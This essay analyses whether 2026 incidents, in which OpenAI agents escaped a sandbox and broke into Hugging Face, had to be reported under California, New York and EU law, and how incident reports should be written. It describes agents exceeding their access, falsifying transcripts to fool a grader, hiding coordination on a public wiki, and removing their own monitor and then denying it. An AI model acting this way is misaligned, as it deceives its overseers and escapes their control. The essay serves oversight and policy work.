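The EU AI Act takes a different approach. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The provider of such a model must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

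- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act's Code of Practice, which companies may sign to help show that they comply, turns "undue delay" into fixed periods. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for the other kinds of harm. Each period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. Until the incident is resolved, the company must update its report at least every four weeks. It must then submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

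| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
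| Protection for staff who report | For those who handle serious risks | None in the Act | Under a general EU directive |

### Did OpenAI have to report the July intrusion?

Under California law, the intrusion clearly falls outside the first three categories, because nobody died or was physically injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI had to report the intrusion only if it met all the conditions of the fourth category.

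| Condition | Evidence that the intrusion met it | Evidence that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Deception against the developer | Agents falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts and planned how to fool the grader | They wrote openly about this in their chains of thought |
| An aim of subverting controls or monitoring | They expected the grader to check their transcripts for cheating | A test's scorer may not count as monitoring |
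| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | ExploitGym measures hacking skill, not deception | The agents were taking a hacking test with some safeguards off |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Hundreds of agents evaded control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight | The actual harm was far below the law's thresholds |

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the intrusion arguably met the first conditions but considered the last the hardest to satisfy. They noted that the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Jonathan Snow, the emergency services official, told lawmakers on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The outside investigators published their evidence of falsified transcripts 16 days later, so his statement did not account for the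 best public evidence of deception.

That evidence doesn't settle whether the incident met the last condition. A regulator could argue that a model need only demonstrate an increased risk of catastrophe, not cause one, and that an unsupervised attack by hundreds of agents demonstrated that risk. OpenAI could reply that almost every improvement in a model's hacking ability increases that risk. OpenAI's position seems slightly stronger, because the law sets such high thresholds for "catastrophic", but a cautious developer would still have filed a report. If the incident was reportable and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, when it linked its agents to the break-in, the report was due by 4 August.

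SB 53's exception for evaluations applies only to the fourth category of incident, deception by a model, and only if the tester designed the evaluation to elicit the deception. A death caused by a model during a test would still be reportable. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exception when it describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. SB 53 also covers models that a developer never releases, so OpenAI could not have relied on Internal Model 1 being only a research model.

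New York's law was not yet in force, but its definition is the same and would have raised the same doubts, as would the Illinois definition. New York's deadline is shorter, at 72 hours, but the governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), says the period starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. This weakens the deadline, because if a developer took a month to decide whether its agents' conduct was deceptive, the 72 hours would not start until the end of that month.

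Of all these texts, the EU's Code of Practice is the most likely to have required a report. OpenAI has signed it, and the intruders' administrator-level access to another company's servers looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. A five-day deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 25 July. The duty is less certain under the Act itself, because its definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI could also have argued that the Act did not cover Internal Model 1, because it excludes models used only for research before they reach the market. That argument would not have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells and which repeated one of the break-ins. But the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, after the intrusion had ended.

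An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the intrusion, according to KQED. But OpenAI was free to decide how much to tell the public. KQED contrasts this with California's data-breach law, which requires hacked companies to disclose breaches. If OpenAI's agents had taken personal information about Hugging Face's customers, Hugging Face might have had to disclose the attack, even though California did not require OpenAI to do so.

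A near miss is even less likely to be reportable. The agent that wrote email-copying scripts but never ran them caused no harm, so under the American state laws it could count only as deception that demonstrated greater catastrophic risk, and nothing disclosed so far suggests that it demonstrated such a risk. The October case, in which an agent removed its own monitor and then denied it, fits the deception category better than the July intrusion does because it happened during ordinary coding work. The state would still have to show that the removal was deliberate and that it increased catastrophic risk. Neither case has led to any of the harms listed in the EU's rules.

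### Protection for employees who speak up

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report dangers. An employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law. SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, but not to journalists.

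It also covers only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of OpenAI's on-call security staff in June might well have qualified, but an engineer on an unrelated product who happened to see the message board probably would not have. California's older whistleblower law could still protect that engineer for reporting a suspected breach of the law, but not for reporting a danger the law permits.

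Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This burden of proof helps the employee in court, because employers can usually find another reason for a dismissal.

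### Filings and enforcement so far

Because the reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how many developers have filed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised summaries from 1 January 2027. If the first summary includes no critical safety incidents from 2026, developers may have ignored the law, or the definition may have excluded everything they saw.

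SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, and an early accusation under the law concerned this duty rather than an incident. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called the group's reading wrong but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". The duty is hard to enforce when the company that wrote the framework can also explain what it meant.

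California's November 2026 lawsuit makes two claims under older laws. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, one alleges unfair competition, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other alleges a public nuisance. Neither claim requires the state to show that the intrusion was a critical safety incident.

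The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The complaint also discloses that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court treated each of 80 cases as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them:

$$80 \times \$2{,}500 \times 2 = \$400{,}000$$

A court might count violations very differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. But for a company of OpenAI's size, the other remedies matter more. The state wants court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices and any profits it made from the alleged misconduct. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. The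 disclosures by Anthropic, Google and Meta support his claim that the problem is common, but they don't show whether OpenAI misled the public about its own safeguards, as the state alleges.

The figure of 80 counts cases that OpenAI reported about itself, not confirmed attacks on other organisations, and the complaint may use "lost control" for events as minor as a blocked attempt. But the public learned of the figure from a lawsuit rather than from any reporting scheme.

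### The White House accord

The federal government has no comparable law. On 29 September, leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". The accord is voluntary and sets no fine for a company that breaks its promises, whereas every reporting duty in SB 53 has a deadline and, for large developers, a penalty.

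The accord could still be useful if the companies published what they had agreed to do. If a company broke a specific public promise, a state could try to treat it as deceptive advertising, which is close to what California alleges about OpenAI's earlier assurances. The state would have a much weaker case if the company had only made a vague promise of good internal controls.

Federal action may also weaken state reporting duties. CBS News notes that Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Even so, by early October, California Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two more bills meant to strengthen AI safeguards and an order calling for research into a "kill switch" for AI agents.

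### Should the duties be wider?

The main argument for wider duties is that the present ones require reports too late. If an AI system had killed 50 people, the government would know without a confidential report. Arnold and Llerena add that a report in the deception category is supposed to help start an investigation, but a developer often cannot know whether an event shows deception or greater risk until somebody has investigated it. They would make model theft and loss of control reportable even without harm, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards.

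They also want reports to cover more, including how long the developer took to detect the event, what incentives the model had, and whether there had been earlier warnings. In July OpenAI could have satisfied SB 53 with a few sentences that left out the alert of 27 June.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Under it, a model acting on its own without a user's request could count as a safety incident even without deception or injury, but only if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm such as mass casualties. OpenAI could therefore have made much the same argument against reporting.

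OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, after lobbying against it the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor for serious incidents while training and testing their models. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned that the cost could create a "moat" protecting established firms from new ones. This risk seems modest while the law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, since training one costs far more than most start-ups can spend. The risk will grow as computing gets cheaper, unless the state raises the threshold.

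In practice, a broad definition of a reportable incident could swamp the Office of Emergency Services, which told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A US Senate bill quoted by Stix and colleagues, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, counts any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators" as a loss of control. If that definition triggered a report, developers would have to report an agent that tidied the wrong folder.

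A law can require a prompt notice only when an agent has reached another organisation's systems or disabled its developer's monitoring, and a regular summary of everything else. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for most events, partly because staff can then concentrate on stopping the harm first. Even if each of OpenAI's 80 cases had needed its own page, a small office could have read them all in a few days.

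A detailed incident report could expose trade secrets or show criminals an unrepaired flaw, so there is good reason to keep some of it from the public at first. But much of what outsiders understood about the July intrusion came from people examining published facts, and CalMatters (2025) notes that SB 53's transparency measures "stop short of full public visibility". The state could release a short public version of a report once the flaw is repaired, and warn other developers sooner without naming the company.

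The most serious objection to a legal duty to report may be that it encourages defensive lawyering. If a report can become evidence in a lawsuit, a company's lawyers have reason to make it vague, delay the moment of "discovery", or discourage staff from searching old records. Anthropic found its break-ins by looking for them, and a law that punished each discovery would discourage further searches. An AI law could keep prompt and honest reports out of damages claims, as American aviation law does with the safety board's reports. It could also require developers to search their records regularly, so that they could not avoid the duty to report by failing to look.

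## What an AI developer's incident report and post-mortem should contain

When a developer's staff find misconduct in its records, they have to decide which cases to tell others about. For about a month in May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on a dormant public wiki. According to SiliconANGLE, a moderator noticed in June and began deleting the messages, and backup pages then appeared. On 21 June, someone on OpenAI's network began browsing the site, and the editing stopped the next day. This suggests that someone at the company knew about the wiki by then, but the case did not become public until September.

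OpenAI later explained that it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and reported it in publications such as system cards. A system card may be suitable for reporting unexpected behavior that stays inside a laboratory, but the wiki's moderator needed to be told by email in June.

### The first hour after an alert

In its August technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI described new rules for such decisions. Some were already in force, and staff were still developing others.

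| Rule | Status in August | How it applies to the summer's events |
|---|---|---|
| Severity triggers, such as an attempt to get round a boundary, or agents coordinating without permission | In development | The failed attempt of 8 May would have qualified, 64 days before the first breach of Hugging Face |
| Notice to security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something | In force, as a goal | One team saw the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it |
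| A pause if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | In force; automatic shutdown if nobody answers was in development | On 19 July, staff would have paused the runs by about 12:33 instead of starting to stop them at 17:37 |
| Named people to decide on pausing, isolating systems, telling outsiders and restarting | In development | OpenAI has not named who could have overruled the advice of 27 June |

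The pause rule would have helped on 19 July, but it might not have changed the advice of 27 June to let the run continue, because that alert was genuine. Agents taking the ExploitGym hacking test were scanning the network. In a hacking test, almost all alerts are genuine, and much of the activity that triggers them is expected. A better rule would be to pause unless staff can show that somebody authorised the activity. This rule would have required staff to pause the run, because nobody had authorised the agents to use the package store to get into the rest of the network.

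OpenAI also wrote the pause rule for alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors, but ordinary security tools raised the alerts in June and July. OpenAI intends its planned severity triggers to cover security signals as well, which should close that gap. Getting people to follow the rule is harder. California alleges that an agent that escaped on 20 September kept running for two hours after OpenAI detected it. If that is true, the rule failed less than a month after OpenAI announced it.

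Pausing a run takes time, which could tempt staff to dismiss a real alert. Suppose severe alerts come twice a week and each pause lasts three hours. The run loses six of the week's 168 hours, or about 4%. If alerts came ten times as often, it would lose more than a third of its time, and staff would be under pressure to stop pausing. A developer should therefore record the reason whenever someone dismisses a severe alert, and have a colleague from another team check a sample of the dismissals.

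The decisions in the last row of the table need different levels of seniority. Any engineer on duty should be able to pause a run, because an unnecessary pause wastes only some computing time. Restarting a run should need the approval of a senior person who has read the evidence, because a premature restart can let the agents out again, as it did in July.

California law requires large developers, which would include Anthropic, Google and Meta, to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. But a company can describe its process without committing to a time limit, so the most useful things to compare are whether each company sets one and who has the authority to stop a run.

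All these rules also depend on monitors that work. METR lists two tests in which its staff spent three weeks attacking a developer's internal monitoring, at Anthropic in March and, with someone from Redwood Research, at OpenAI in October. Both tests found new weaknesses. Both companies deserve credit for allowing the tests, but the October result is a reason to doubt that a lack of alerts means an agent is behaving well.

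### Investigating the conduct and its causes

Stopping an agent does not explain why it misbehaved. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, METR proposed that developers log such incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead or at least review the investigation of the worst ones. The Decoder summarises the questions METR wants answered.

Investigators would establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. They would also ask whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

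The remaining questions are about what in training caused the behaviour. Investigators would look for training runs that had rewarded it, find out whether it had appeared suddenly, and judge whether the developer's planned changes would remove the cause. Answering these questions requires much more access than reading logs does, and OpenAI gave the outside investigators only part of that access in the summer.

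| Access METR proposes | What the outside investigators had |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved, to see whether it misbehaves again in similar situations | No access to Internal Model 1, which did most of the damage |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | About 1,300 transcripts by the third visit, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
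| Searches of the training data, using an AI model to find similar conduct | Outside the agreed scope |
| For the most thorough inquiries, retraining a model without some of the data | Outside the agreed scope |

By 23 July, before the investigators arrived, OpenAI had shut down almost every version of Internal Model 1 and locked its files away. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it left the investigators unable to test any explanation of the model's behavior. Because OpenAI kept the files, it could still let investigators run a sealed copy on a disconnected machine.

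Retraining costs the most but gives the best evidence about causes. OpenAI believes that rewards for breaking out of limits contributed to the July behaviour. If it trained a copy without those rewards and the copy attacked just as often, the rewards could not have been the main cause. Repeating a whole training run could be too expensive, so investigators would probably repeat only its last stage or use a smaller model, which would make the result less certain.

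Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the scope of a crash investigation as OpenAI limited METR's, according to Fortune (2026). The comparison is fair, but METR has none of a crash investigator's legal powers. It could only accept OpenAI's terms or stay out, which would have left the public with only the companies' accounts.

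Investigators should also test benign explanations for a harmful action as thoroughly as alarming ones. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a harmful action does not prove that a model is misaligned, because the model may have acted for benign reasons. The post adds that researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found such reasons. In 2026, however, Anthropic began with a fairly benign explanation, that its models believed they were in a simulation, and its own experiments then undermined that explanation.

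### Evaluators inside the company

Investigators who arrive after an incident depend on whatever the developer has kept. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the developer before an incident happens, with roughly an employee's access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI.

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the finished version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. This seems right, since OpenAI never intended to release Internal Model 1 and would have had no reason to send it for a pre-release test. Apollo has an interest in the argument, because it has since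 become one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. An embedded assessor might not have prevented the intrusion either, since OpenAI's own employees saw the message board in May and the agents went on using it.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. A good claim to test would be OpenAI's that its current monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the first breach.

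Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that other evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. Accenture is large enough that it may not need Anthropic's business, but a consultant hoping for more work still has a reason to be lenient.

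According to the same 15 October update, a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face, whose staff know better than most how a developer's agents appear to an outside organization.

Zvi welcomes the assessors OpenAI chose for its 16 November agreements but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

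The companies and evaluators have also argued over who decides what to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it removes confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major removals. Anthropic's approval right is more worrying, because new evaluators have the least reputation to support a complaint.

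Evaluators also need the developer's staff to be willing to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. An agreement with an evaluator should state what employees may share, so that they know what they can say without risking their jobs.

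### A public report, field by field

Most readers will never see inside a developer, so they depend on its published account. The outline below covers what that account should contain.

| Field | What the developer should state | The 2026 record |
|---|---|---|
| Chronology | When each event happened, when a person or tool first noticed it, and when somebody acted | OpenAI timed many of its agents' actions to the minute, but not the alert of 27 June |
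| Task | What the agent had to do, and whether it could do it by permitted means | Nine of the 22 accounts in Bouke's audit leave it unclear whether the task was possible |
| Attempts | How many out-of-scope actions the agents tried, and how many the environment blocked | Accounts mostly describe the attempts that succeeded |
| Stopping | Whether the agent could stop or call a person, and whether it tried | Only one of the 22 accounts indicates whether the agent had a way to stop |
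| Safeguards | Which protections were on, off or missing | OpenAI listed the ones it had left off |
| Affected parties | Whom the agents affected, what they reached, and when the developer told each party | OpenAI told Australia's government 30 days after detecting the Medicare case |
| Causes | Each suspected cause, with the evidence and a level of confidence | Anthropic withdrew much of its July explanation in September |
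| Redactions | Where the developer removed something, why, and whether it affects the conclusions | The outside investigators marked many of OpenAI's removals |
| Corrections | The date, the old statement and the new one | OpenAI added dated updates above its first statement |

Detection times need their own entry. OpenAI's table of key events starts on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the package store, and includes the security incident that staff opened on 5 July, after the store had collapsed. OpenAI left out the late-May sighting and the 27 June alert, although it describes both elsewhere in the document. Someone who read only the table would conclude that staff first noticed trouble on 5 July.

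The chronology should also include blocked attempts. At 12:56 on 6 July, less than 12 hours after the rebuilt package store came online, OpenAI recorded three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through it. Agents succeeded 35 hours later, so a monitor that counted failures could have given staff more than a day's warning.

Counts of blocked attempts would also help outsiders separate an agent's conduct from the weakness of its sandbox. In Bouke's notation, *a* is the chance of an out-of-scope attempt at each step and *b* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The chances of a success and of a blocked attempt are then

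$$\text{success} = ab, \qquad \text{blocked} = a(1-b)$$

The attempt rate, *a*, includes both successful and blocked attempts. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and makes 40 attempts, of which 10 succeed and 30 are blocked. Then *a* is 4%, and *b*, the share of attempts that succeed, is 25%. If the developer published only the 10 successes, readers could not tell whether the agent tried 10 times in a sandbox that blocked nothing or 500 times in one that blocked almost everything.

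Bouke proposes a shorter minimum list for incident reports. It covers whether the task was possible, whether the agent could stop and whether it did, what let the action succeed, how many agents took part and how they shared information, and the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure. The list would fit on a regulator's form, but Bouke derived it from the information used in his model, so it leaves out the affected parties, the confidence in each cause, and corrections.

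He would also like researchers to have a record with one row for every attempt. A developer has to plan for this. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received had no timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI told them it did not have enough time or computing power to reconstruct them all. It retrieved exact timestamps for 20 actions, which the investigators used to check their own estimates.

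The report should record whether the agent tried to stop, because this affects the remedy. An agent that never tries to stop may need different training, whereas an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up and needed a stop command that worked.

METR's (2026) short account of two of its own security incidents is a good example of a report for affected parties. In one incident, in March, an attacker stole a key to METR's account for public AI models from a researcher's exposed machine. METR distinguishes the data that attackers reached from sensitive data that they could have reached but, it believes, did not. It describes the researcher by level of access, not by name. The account is a weaker example of prompt reporting, since METR did not publish it until 31 August.

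Giving a confidence level for each finding would ease the conflict between speed and accuracy. In July, Anthropic could have labelled the test machines' internet access as confirmed, and its explanation that the models believed they were in a simulation as unverified. It would then have had to update that explanation in September instead of withdrawing it. METR similarly suggests that a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts while a full investigation takes weeks or months.

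*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the causes of an incident into features of the system (such as its training), the circumstances in which it was working, and errors in how it understood or carried out the task. Developers can use these three categories to check that their list of causes is complete. Anthropic's July post concentrated on the circumstances, and using this scheme would have prompted the company to give the other two categories more attention.

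Some details have to stay secret. Anthropic gives two reasons for withholding safety information: malicious people could use it, and some of it is commercially sensitive. These reasons deserve different treatment because a developer can publish details of a software flaw once the software's maker has fixed it, but a trade secret may stay valuable for years.

In 2026, commercial secrecy seems to have been a greater obstacle than security concerns to understanding why the agents misbehaved. OpenAI described the break-ins in considerable technical detail, including flaws it had reported to JFrog. When Wijk and colleagues explain a removal from their report, they usually cite OpenAI's intellectual property. They put paraphrased reasoning in curly brackets to show where OpenAI would not allow the original words. A developer should go further and state whether each removal protects security, a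 trade secret or a third party. An attacker would learn very little from most of the fields in the outline.

### "Rogue" and "misconfiguration"

Two words often used for these incidents, "rogue" and "misconfiguration", don't show who made which decision. Newspapers often call these agents "rogue", as Fortune did in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The word suggests a machine that turned on its makers, and it draws attention away from the people who trained the agents and let the run continue. Developers tend to prefer "misconfiguration", which suggests a wrong setting and draws attention away from what the agents did.

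The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel started a similar argument when he called the agents' groups on the message board "civilizations". According to Fortune, he wanted more people to know about the outside investigation, but critics replied that the human-like language drew attention away from OpenAI's responsibility. The experiment by Hou and colleagues suggests that human-like wording alone has little effect on readers' views of AI. The critics' point about responsibility is stronger, though bland technical language can draw attention away from it just as much.

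In one example from OpenAI's technical report, a test run used a credential that agents had taken from Hugging Face to retrieve more of that company's data. OpenAI called the method "creative use of combinations of publicly available tools in unexpected ways". It would be plainer to say that agents used a stolen credential to copy private data, over an internet connection that OpenAI had not meant them to have. This wording makes clear what the agents did and that OpenAI's sandbox failed, without making any claim about what the agents wanted.

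### The advice of 27 June in blameless form

The outline applies to a single decision as well as a whole incident. A blameless post-mortem on the advice of 27 June would start by separating what OpenAI has disclosed from the questions reviewers would still need to ask.

| Question | Disclosed | Still to establish |
|---|---|---|
| What did staff see? | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network; responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found the message board | The time of the alert, and how long the tracing took |
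| What did they decide? | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Who received the advice, and who could have overruled it |
| What did they know? | They were dealing with a hacking test | Whether anyone had told them about the late-May sighting or the wiki |
| What could they do? | In August, OpenAI was still developing a tool to halt such runs "quickly and conclusively" | Whether stopping the run in June would have been slow or disruptive |
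| What followed? | By 29 June, agents could run their own commands on the package store; it collapsed late on 4 July | How much of this a pause would have prevented |

Reviewers would then ask why the advice seemed sensible at the time. The most likely reason is that scanning a network looks normal in a hacking test. Staff may also have had no quick way to stop one run without disturbing others. A third possibility is that the alert reached people who did not know what their colleagues had seen in May. The public evidence supports the first two explanations only indirectly. For the third, OpenAI has confirmed a similar gap in knowledge among the leaders who handled the July outage, but not among the on-call staff in June.

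Each explanation leads to a different remedy. If hacking looked normal, every hacking test should have a list of permitted targets, and activity anywhere else should pause the run automatically. If stopping was difficult, the new tool matters most. If the warning from May never arrived, the company needs a shared log that on-call staff check before they give advice. The post-mortem should give each remedy an owner and a deadline.

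OpenAI could test the first explanation by giving a disguised version of the alert to engineers who don't know the case. If eight out of ten would also let the run continue, replacing the person who gave the advice would achieve little. Reviewers would still have to ask whether managers had knowingly accepted this kind of risk to keep the tests running.

OpenAI wrote in August that it was still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents, so a fuller account may follow. The involvement of lawyers could make that account shorter. Outside counsel took part in the response, and OpenAI retained CrowdStrike to assist them. In the United States, analysis done for a company's lawyers may be privileged, though the underlying facts are not. Opponents in a lawsuit cannot normally demand to see privileged material.

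Privilege lets a company ask its lawyers frank questions, but it can also keep the company from learning from an incident. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and investigators about ordinary data breaches. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, and limited which employees could read the findings. There is no evidence that this happened at OpenAI, which published a long list of planned changes. But California's lawsuit gives anyone now writing about the June advice a reason to be brief.

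A developer can reduce the problem by keeping two documents. Its lawyers can assess liability in a privileged document, while its engineers record the facts, causes and remedies in a second one. The company accepts that a court may read the second document, which should go to everyone who might be on call for the next alert.
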